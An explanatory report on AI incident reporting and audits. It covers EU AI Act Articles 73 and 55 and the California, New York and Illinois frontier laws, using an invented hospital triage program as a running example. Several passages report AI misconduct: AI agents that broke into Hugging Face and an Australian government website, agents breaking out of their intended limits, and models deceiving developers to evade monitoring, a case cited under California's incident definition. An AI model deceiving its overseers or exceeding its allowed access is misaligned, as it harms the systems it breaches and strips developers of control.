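# Incident reporting and technical audits for high-risk AI systems

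## What incident reporting and technical audits are meant to do

Incident reporting and technical audits let people outside a company learn whether its AI systems are safe enough. Under an incident-reporting rule, a company must tell an authority when one of its systems has caused harm or, under some rules, has come close to it. In a technical audit, someone examines a system and the practices around it against stated criteria and documents the result. Governments have long collected reports of aircraft incidents, vehicle defects and bad reactions to vaccines, and accountants have long audited company books. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have since extended reporting duties to AI.

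A system's developer usually knows more about it than anyone else, but also gains from releasing it early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off too soon to keep a launch on schedule. It adds that developers cannot foresee everything their systems will do when other people use them.

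### An invented example: the triage system

Suppose a software company sells hospitals a program that ranks patients waiting in an emergency department by urgency. A nurse enters each arriving patient's age, sex and main complaint, and bedside monitors supply pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The program, which the company trained on records of past emergency visits, scores each patient from 0 to 100 and puts the highest score at the top of the waiting list. A nurse can move anyone up or down by hand. The program only proposes whom a doctor should see next and does not make diagnoses.

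A program that ranks hospital patients by urgency could fail in several ways. Its training records may include few older women whose heart attacks began with nausea and tiredness instead of chest pain, so it ranks such patients too low. The hospital may also buy new monitors that send an empty field when the finger sensor slips off, and the program may treat the empty field as a normal reading. On a crowded night, nurses may stop questioning the program's ranking, so nobody catches either mistake. In each case a very sick person waits too long, and people in the waiting room can't tell which failure caused the delay.

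### What makes a system high-risk

A high-risk AI system is one whose failure can seriously harm health, safety or rights. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, defines the term legally and gives two ways a system can qualify.

One way a system can qualify as high-risk is through its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, covers software that filters job applications or scores people's creditworthiness, and point 5(d) names emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes a draft example for this point that is almost exactly the invented case, a system that prioritises emergency department patients without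 any clinical assessment.

A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The Act allows this exception when the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exception never covers a system that profiles people. The company decides whether its own product qualifies, but it must document its reasons and register the system. The triage system is very unlikely to qualify, because its ranking affects who waits.

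The other route applies to products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, machinery, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk on this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. A conformity assessment is the procedure a company uses to show, before sale, that its system meets the legal requirements. A notified body is an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out such assessments.

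A safety component is meant to prevent harm, or would endanger people or property if it failed. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* illustrates both parts of this definition. A camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near has a safety purpose. Software that times the closing of lift doors also counts, even if it exists only for efficiency, because a fault could injure someone. A music recommender in a toy does not count. Lawmakers narrowed the definition in an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), because they feared that the old wording covered too much. Convenience and performance features are now excluded unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

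A system can fall under both routes. If the company adds advice on the care of individual patients, the triage system probably becomes a medical device too. Both sets of duties then apply, according to *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's reading of the Commission's draft. The lawyer Nils Lölfing told Eglovitch, in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026), that the product route covers devices that need a notified body's approval, roughly Class IIa and above in the EU's grading of medical devices. A company on both routes follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

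Companies do not have to meet the high-risk rules yet. The rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026.

### Why frontier models are a separate category

The high-risk test depends on what a system is for, so it works badly for the most capable general-purpose models. The same model can draft letters, write software and form part of a hospital's triage program. Lawmakers have therefore looked for other criteria, mostly the amount of computation used in training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the AI Act and 10²⁶ in a since-rescinded US executive order. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also uses a computing threshold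 to define which companies that train these models count as frontier developers.

Developers can estimate computation before training starts, whereas test results come only afterwards, but computation is an indirect measure of danger. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by ability and include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They want auditors of these systems to examine misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Some of these risks exist before customers can use the model, because a company may use it internally first.

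### Providers, deployers and incidents

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has one developed and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. In the triage case, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Each has only part of the information, since the company knows the code and training data and the hospital sees the patients. The hospital might take on the provider's duties if it began using the scores to decide whom to send home, because that would change the system's purpose.

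"Incident" has no single agreed definition. In draft guidance on reporting, the European Commission (2025) noted that the AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether an incident must have caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition many others borrow, counts only events that led to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

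If the triage system puts a woman with a heart attack fourteenth in the queue and she dies in the waiting room, that is an incident. If a nurse sees how pale she is and moves her to the top, it is a near miss, although the system made the same mistake in both cases.

The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which it defines as events that result in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The woman's death would qualify, but the nurse's rescue would not. California's equivalent for frontier developers, the "critical safety incident", includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. New York has adopted the same definition.

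These choices determine what an authority can learn. Under the EU wording, a hospital whose nurses correct the triage program's ranking twenty times a week may have nothing to report until they miss an error. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open how to count a recurring fault. Nobody has settled whether one error in the program that harms nine people in six hospitals counts as one incident or nine.

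### How a report should lead to less harm

Incident reporting is meant to make the same event happen less often. For that to work, someone has to detect the event and report it, someone else has to analyse the report, and the provider has to correct the fault.

Detection is the easiest step to overlook. Patients die in emergency departments even when the software works properly, so staff may never suspect that a bad ranking contributed to a death. The AI Act requires providers to collect data on how a system performs after sale (post-market monitoring), but that data may include only the system's scores and not what happened to the patients. Sidhu and colleagues argue that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Faults in a cloud service are much easier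 to notice than a bad ranking, and the figure excludes incidents that nobody noticed.

People who notice a problem may not report it because they are unsure whether it qualifies or fear blame. The reporting rate, or the share of incidents that people report, can be low even where the law requires reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of this for vaccine reactions. They suggest that reporting works best where companies and regulators both want the problem solved, or where the law gives some protection to those who report. For example, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

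Investigators need records to analyze an incident. To explain the woman's place in the queue, an investigator would want the version of the program, its input readings, the score and a record of what the nurse did next. If the hospital overwrites the scores every night, the investigator may learn little more than that she died. The authority also needs staff to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably outweigh the cost. They recommend starting with a narrow set of reportable events, because broad criteria in other fields have produced so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find.

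A provider may dispute the cause of an incident or put off an expensive repair, and whether the flaw gets fixed then depends on whether the authority can order a repair. A repair at one hospital does not help the others until they install it. If a rival company's program has the same flaw, its customers benefit only if the authority passes the finding on. Success is also hard to measure by counting reports, since the number may rise simply because nurses have learned to file them.

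### How an audit should lead to less harm

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or describing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true. An audit can involve both. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. This gives outsiders assurance, meaning justified confidence that a claim about safety is true. The hospital cannot inspect the triage system's training data, but it can rely on an auditor who has. How far it can rely on the auditor depends on how much the auditor accepted without checking.

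An audit starts from criteria. The auditor needs access to the system to test it against those criteria and reach a finding. If the auditor finds a fault, the finding should lead the provider to correct it or someone else to refuse the system.

A criterion for the triage system might be that its top group includes at least 95% of patients who turn out to need immediate care, for men and women and at every age. Without a number like that, two auditors could look at the same results and disagree about whether the system passed. Setting criteria is the first step, and it is the weak one at present for high-risk AI in the EU. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would spell out the Act's requirements. One of these standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the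 bodies are still developing the rest.

Developers usually decide what access auditors get. Brundage and colleagues found that frontier developers who share non-public information with outsiders mostly do so under private contracts, and that they can influence what the outsiders examine, when they examine it, and what they publish. An auditor who sees only a model's inputs and outputs will also miss things that an auditor with access to its internals might find.

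An auditor with full access can still test the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system by one part in isolation. An auditor would make this error by running the triage model on clean historical records without checking how a hospital's monitors feed data into it. An auditor who depends on the provider for income also has a reason to soften findings, and even an honest finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the provider changes the system. Brundage and colleagues would have audit findings lapse automatically once their underlying assumptions no longer hold.

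There is some evidence that finding problems through testing can lead to fixes. Government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in frontier models before release, and the developers voluntarily fixed them. If a provider does not act, the result depends on someone who can refuse the system, such as a notified body that withholds its certificate or a hospital that declines to buy.

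### Why each needs the other

Auditors look for faults that somebody has thought of. An auditor who knows the medical literature would check how the triage system treats older women without chest pain, and could find that error before the first hospital installs the program. Hardly anyone would think to test for the empty field from a monitor that was not yet on sale. Sidhu and colleagues list unexpected behaviour, deliberate attacks and unforeseen uses as typical sources of failures that testing before release misses. Reporting can pick up these failures because, as Bommasani and colleagues put it, regulators do not have to specify the harms in advance. For example, a rule that requires a report of any death linked to the system would cover a death caused by the empty field.

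Incident reports usually arrive after someone has been harmed, which makes them a poor way to learn about a failure that could kill thousands. They also miss harm that isn't a distinct event. If a hospital's AI system makes one group of patients wait eleven minutes longer on average, no nurse will see anything to report on a given night, but an auditor with a year of records could quickly find the difference.

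Incident reporting and audits can also fix weaknesses in each other. After a report about the empty field, auditors can add missing readings to their tests for every triage product. Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger a new review. Auditors can also check whether the hospital keeps the records that a later investigation would need.

For this reason, one suggestion from Bommasani and colleagues looks doubtful. They propose that a developer who tests enough before release and publishes a summary could earn an exemption from some mandatory reporting. This would reward testing, as intended, but it would also remove the duty to report faults that the tests missed.

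## Which events must be reported, by whom and how fast

In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the national body that enforces product safety law (the market surveillance authority) in the country where the incident happened. Frontier developers have separate duties under another article of the Act and under laws in California, New York and Illinois. Most of these duties begin only once someone has been hurt, and the main dispute is whether they should begin earlier.

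### The four harms in the EU definition

An incident or malfunction counts as serious under the AI Act if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as malfunctions. Nearly any error by the triage program would therefore qualify as a malfunction, and the list of harms is the main limit on which errors are serious.

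One of the four reportable events is death or serious harm to someone's health, which in the Commission's draft includes a temporary loss of some bodily function or a longer stay in hospital. Another is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the loss of a power substation that would take years to replace. A six-hour blackout that left the equipment intact would probably not count, although any deaths it caused would. Harm to property or the environment must also be serious. For property, the Commission considers whether the owner can still use it for its purpose, and says the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

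The remaining harm is a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not require this breach to be serious, but the Commission wants reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. Its examples include a hiring system that excludes candidates by gender and a credit-scoring system that rejects people from certain neighbourhoods. But the same draft also uses a single refused loan to illustrate indirect harm, so a bank could reasonably wonder whether one bad decision is enough. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the definition's vague terms, and the academic article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the problem of how to apply the threshold uniformly.

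Harm is indirect when, for example, a person acts on the system's error. In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to the triage case, an AI system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses a condition that would have been easy to find. Under the proposed test, such harm counts if it probably would not have happened without the malfunction. The Commission would exclude harm that results from unexpected errors by users, which gives a provider some room to blame the hospital. But it is easy to foresee that a nurse will trust the ranking on a crowded night, so that defence should fail in the triage case.

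### Deadlines, and who has to meet them

A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood of this, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The limit is two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states at once. A provider that lacks some of the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

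A deployer, such as a hospital, will often know about an incident before the provider, such as a software company, does. Under Article 26 of the Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Commission proposes to read "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

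Under the July 2026 changes to the AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, on its own general-purpose model reports instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Office then informs the national authority.

In several industries, other reporting laws largely replace Article 73. Under the AI Act, a provider that already has an equivalent reporting duty under EU law must report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the same limit applies to medical devices. The European Commission extends this limit to AI that helps run electricity, gas, water and road traffic, because EU laws on essential services already require incident reports there. On that reading, few incidents would have to be reported under the Act as harm to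 infrastructure. Article 73 does not apply to AI components of cars and aircraft. An authority that collected only Article 73 reports would therefore miss many of the most serious failures of AI in the EU.

### What happens after a report

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples include updating software, overwriting training data and changing log files.

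This rule matters most when a provider wants to repair a fault at once. If the triage company found the empty-field error one night, it could protect patients in other hospitals by sending out a new version, but the update might destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The Act requires the company to inform the authority first, but does not require it to wait for permission. A company that keeps a copy of the old version and its logs could inform the authority and send out the update the same night.

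The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance law, which can include ordering a recall. It can demand the provider's documentation and training data, and can obtain the source code if those are not enough. It must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, even if it takes no action.

Article 73 does not require anyone to warn other hospitals that use the same program. The draft's section on the Commission's own role in the process contains only an unfinished line about an alert system for other authorities.

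### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Article 73 of the AI Act probably binds nobody yet, although it formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the sections that contain the high-risk test and most of the duties attached to it. These sections now start to apply in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

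The amending law did not delay Chapter IX, which contains Article 73. The client briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that provisions without a new date apply from 2 August 2026. An online edition of the Act, *Article 73*, gives the same start date for the article.

However, two other provisions mean that the reporting duty does not yet cover any system. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems, and no system is legally high-risk until the high-risk test applies. Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system on sale today falls within that exemption. This is an inference from how the articles fit together, since the amending law does not explicitly postpone Article 73. The opposite reading would require companies to report incidents involving systems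 in a legal category that does not yet exist.

The exemption will also continue after the delay ends. If the triage company starts selling its program before 2 December 2027 and never significantly redesigns it, a death at a private hospital in 2029 possibly won't have to be reported by anyone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and that deadline would probably cover those used in public hospitals.

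The guidance is unfinished too. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue it, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until that September, and it took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that a final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The 24-hour rule for hospitals and the narrow reading of fundamental rights could therefore still change.

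### The triage system, with a death and without one

Suppose the company starts selling the triage program in January 2028, as a listed Annex III system and not as a medical device. On 1 March a woman with a heart attack dies in the waiting room after the program puts her fourteenth in the queue. On 6 March a doctor reviewing the case sees her score and suspects that it delayed her treatment.

The 10-day limit starts on 6 March at the earliest, because until then the staff know about a death but not about a malfunction. Under the draft guidance, the hospital has until 7 March to tell the company. The company must report as soon as it suspects a link, and by 16 March at the latest if the 10 days run from when the hospital became aware. Under the Act, they run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, but the draft guidance does not explain when the deployer's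 awareness counts. If the report arrives on 16 March, the authority has until 23 March to act.

Causation is the harder problem, because some patients with heart attacks die even when doctors treat them at once. If prompt treatment saves 40 of every 100 patients like her and delayed treatment saves 20, then 80 of every 100 patients who wait will die, and 20 of those 80 would have lived with prompt treatment. The chance that the delay caused any one death is therefore one in four. A company that applied the "more probable than not" version of the Commission's test would report none of the 80 deaths, although its program had caused 20 of them. The Act's own wording, "reasonable likelihood", is looser, and when someone has died, a suspicion is enough to start the duty to report. A cautious company would report these deaths, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could cite the stricter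 version of the test.

If a nurse instead moves the woman up in time and she recovers fully, the Commission would still call the ranking error a malfunction. But neither the hospital nor the company has to report it to the authority, because it has led to none of the four harms. The company might learn of the error through post-market monitoring if the hospital shares its record of manual changes, but the company can keep that information internal.

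The company might have had to report the case if the facts had been slightly different. If the nurse had stepped in half an hour later and the woman had needed a longer hospital stay, the company would have had 15 days to report serious harm to health. If the program had ranked women lower than equally sick men in every hospital that used it, the company might have had to report a breach of the right to equal treatment, even if nobody had died.

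If the company adds advice on patient care and the program becomes a medical device, the woman's death would fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead of Article 73. The regulation also counts malfunctions that might have led to death as serious incidents, so the nurse's rescue could become reportable too. It is odd that an extra feature that doesn't affect the ranking error should decide whether an authority hears about the error.

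### Why frontier models have different triggers

Article 73 suits products whose providers know their customers, but a frontier developer may not know which hospital has built a triage tool on its model. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so an accident with an unreleased model may not be covered. A duty to report that begins only after people have died also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. Lawmakers have therefore looked for earlier signs of danger that could trigger a report, such as a model deceiving the people who monitor it or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

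**The EU.** Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

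The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not the models inside them, so developers rely on a voluntary code for the details. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers two days to first report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that companies that sign the code must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and give customers and outsiders a clear way to report them. These sources partly make up for the developer's limited view of how its model is used.

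It is less clear whether the Act itself covers a cyberattack by a model when nobody is hurt. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but are not binding, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think OpenAI had to report it, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported.

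**California.** SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.

The California Legislature's analysis of the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The enacted law also counts serious injuries towards the 50.

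The fourth kind of incident can be reportable even if no one is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

California does not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone is hurt, whereas a developer that has signed the EU code has five days to report the theft. Developers in California must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

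**New York and Illinois.** New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours and use essentially the same definition as California. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that in Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. That makes it harder for a company to delay reporting until it finishes its own investigation, as OpenAI did in 2026 after one of its agents breached an Australian government website.

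However, a shorter deadline achieves little if the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow. Fischer and Presta found that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of its intended limits clearly met the American definition. They add that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such cases.

| Rule | Who reports | First report due | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
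| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |

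**China.** China relies mainly on general cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025, national measures have required most network operators to report cybersecurity incidents above a set severity within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than those for AI in Europe or the United States. But the measures concern harm to networks and data, and would not obviously cover a program that ranked a patient wrongly.

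### Whether near misses should count

The main argument for including near misses is that whether an error hurts anyone often depends on luck. If nurses catch 19 of every 20 dangerous rankings, a rule that covers only harm leaves out 95% of the evidence about the fault. On average, the program would make 20 dangerous errors before one produced a reportable injury, whereas the authority could hear about the first error if near misses were included.

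EU law in other fields already covers events that have not yet caused serious harm. The rules for essential services cover incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption as well as those that have caused it. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report any security weakness that they know attackers are exploiting, even if the attacks have not yet done serious damage. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the timetable: an early warning within 24 hours, an initial assessment within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

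The objection to including near misses is that reporting them would burden both reporters and authorities. The European Commission defends the limit to serious incidents because authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action from them. If nurses at each of 300 hospitals corrected the triage ranking 20 times a week, one product would generate 312,000 corrections a year. Most would be ordinary disagreements about how to rank two moderately ill patients, and somebody at each hospital would have to separate them from the dangerous errors. Busy staff might stop recording corrections, which would leave the provider with less information than before.

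The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined reportable incidents for frontier models more broadly than California does. It covered several events in which no one was injured, including the theft of a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced this with California's definition. Developers that work in both states now have one definition to follow, but they will not have to tell New York about the theft of a model that has not yet been used to hurt anyone.

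The burden is a strong reason not to require reports of every near miss, but a weaker reason to exempt the worst ones. There are few frontier developers, and theft of a model's weights is rare enough that an authority could read every report. Reporting can also be partly voluntary. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. For the triage program, a law could require a report when a patient who needed immediate care was ranked outside the top group and only a nurse's intervention prevented serious harm. Hospitals could send the remaining corrections to the provider as monthly totals, and the provider could alert the authority if the rate rose sharply. The authority would then have some warning about the empty-field error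 before it killed anyone, without reading 312,000 reports.

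## What an incident report contains and how its cause is found

The deadlines for reporting an AI incident start when somebody becomes aware of it, so an authority never hears about a failure that nobody notices. When a company does report an incident, what the authority learns depends on the form the company has to fill in and on whether anyone kept the records needed to find the cause.

### How companies notice incidents

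Developers of general-purpose models rely first on software to detect possible incidents. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise harmful content, screen users' requests and the model's answers in real time, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Suspicious exchanges then go to slower classifiers that use more computation. Other software periodically searches the stored logs for failures that the real-time checks cannot detect. Staff have to separate real incidents from false alarms, which gets harder as alerts increase.

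People still detect many incidents that monitoring software misses. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied incidents at Microsoft and found that people, rather than monitors, detected 38.3% of those in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common in the generative AI services (11.0% against 3.8%), so more sensitive monitors would probably have given staff extra work. Generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve, partly because many human reports had to move between teams.

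These incidents were faults in a service. About half were drops in performance, which customers notice quickly. Only 14.5% were invalid model outputs, the closest equivalent to a wrong triage score.

A classifier that searches for harmful content would not flag a triage score of 38 out of 100. The company could instead count empty readings and send an alert if a hospital that normally produces two a day produces 40. If the hospital shared its diagnoses, the company could also check monthly for heart attack patients with low scores. Without such checks, the company depends on someone like the doctor who reviewed the woman's death and thought to look at her score.

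People also need a channel for reporting what they notice. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 frontier developers and found that only six clearly described one, although some of the others may have channels that their policies don't mention.

### What the proposed forms ask for

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems is *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). A company uses the same form for initial, follow-up and final reports, and ticks a box to show which one it is submitting.

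The OECD's list of questions is meant for anyone who knows of an incident, including the people it affected. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible questions from four existing sources. They kept 29 that appeared in at least three sources or added something essential, and made seven of them compulsory.

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) drew up a longer list for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mainly for mandatory reporting. They based it on 12 AI databases and documents, and on reporting systems in transport, health care and cybersecurity.

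| | Commission's draft form | OECD criteria (Perset and colleagues) | CSET components (Dixon and Frase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Incident, detection, provider's awareness, next report | First known occurrence (optional) | First and last known occurrence |
| System identity | EU registration number, name, model, serial and batch numbers, software version | Name and version (optional) | System card, model card, datasheet |
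| Cause | Free text: likely cause at first, root causes in the final report | Compulsory choice from a list, such as "direct cause" or "human error"; optional questions on data and model | Technical and other factors, recorded separately |
| Harm | Eight categories | Type and severity compulsory; amounts optional | Type, plus seven severity factors |
| People affected | Number of users | Groups and numbers (optional) | Users and non-users, and whether one group suffered more |
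| Corrective action | Action so far, further investigation planned, review of the risk assessment | Action taken (optional) | Description of the response |

The system and model cards in CSET's list describe how a system works, what it is for and how its developers tested it. A datasheet does the same for the training data. The Commission asks for none of these on its form. Some of the form's fields, such as the batch number, suit a physical product better than a program.

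In the triage case, the most important difference between the forms is how they count the people affected. The Commission asks for the number of "users", who in this case are nurses, not the patients the program can kill. A company that took the question literally could report a patient's death and count only four nurses as affected. The OECD and CSET lists both cover people who never used the system.

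Dates can be ambiguous too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the end of an incident could mean the day the harm stopped or the day the company fixed the system. For the triage program, that could be the night the woman died or the day, months later, when the last hospital installed a repair. The Commission also asks for the "date and time" of detection, but its format includes only a year, month and day, although minutes matter in an emergency department.

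These choices depend on what a report is for. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list the policy goal first among seven choices in designing a reporting system. The OECD wants reports that identify an event and classify it alongside events in other countries. A dead patient's daughter should be able to file one, so the form cannot require a software version she has no way of knowing. Perset and colleagues suggest that further rules could be used to collect details about causes from companies with inside access.

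Dixon and Frase want incident reports to help explain what happened. They found that public databases seldom contain the technical details needed to find a root cause, probably because developers do not publish them. They would require companies to provide these details. They accept that some facts will emerge only later, and want an independent agency, similar to the US National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate significant cases.

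The Commission combines the two purposes by asking for an alert first and an explanation later. This order is sensible because a company that had to explain everything at once would either report late or guess. But the Commission's form for the final report has only one open text box for root causes, with no prompts about data, equipment or staffing. A company could fill it in with "software error, now corrected", and the authority would then have to use its separate power to demand documents.

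A list of possible causes would make reports easier to compare, though it could also lead people to put an unfamiliar failure in the wrong category. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, recommend collecting both structured and unstructured data, which here would mean keeping the text box and adding a list beside it. A list would also help the Commission align its approach with the OECD's, an aim it stated in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). At present, somebody would have to read each European report to work out which of the OECD's causes it described.

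### The triage death on day 2 and after the investigation

In the invented case, the woman died on 1 March 2028, and a doctor first suspected the triage program on 6 March. Suppose the hospital told the company on 7 March, and the company sent its initial report on 8 March and finished its investigation at the end of June. If the company counted patients as well as users, the main entries might look like this.

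| Field | Initial report, 8 March | Final report, 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Death on 1 March; detected on 6 March; company aware on 7 March | Fault began on 12 February, when the first hospital installed new monitors |
| System | Registration number and software version 2.3 | The same, plus the model of the monitor |
| What happened | Score of 38; ranked fourteenth; died in the waiting room | The program treated an empty oxygen reading as 98%, a normal value |
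| Cause | Unknown; possibly too few older women without chest pain in the training data | No handling of empty readings; no test with the new monitors; no nurse free to check the ranking |
| People affected | One patient known; other hospitals not yet checked | 410 patients ranked on a false reading at six hospitals; nine probably harmed |
| Action | Logs and a copy of version 2.3 saved; nurses told to check low scores by hand | Update asks a nurse to measure any missing value; five of the six hospitals have installed it |
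| Risk assessment | Not yet reviewed | Reviewed and found inadequate, because it ignored missing readings |

On 8 March the company can copy most of the facts from its own records and the hospital's. Its suspicion that the score was low because the woman had nausea rather than chest pain turns out to be mostly wrong, though it was reasonable, because older women's heart attacks often begin with nausea. When investigators rerun the case with chest pain instead, the score rises only from 38 to 43, and she would still have been twelfth in the queue.

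The investigators find the answer in the monitor's memory, which holds an oxygen reading of 86%, taken four minutes after the program scored her, when the finger sensor was back in place. With that reading, the program gives a score of 81 and ranks her second. They can work this out only because somebody kept the inputs, the old version of the program and the monitor's data.

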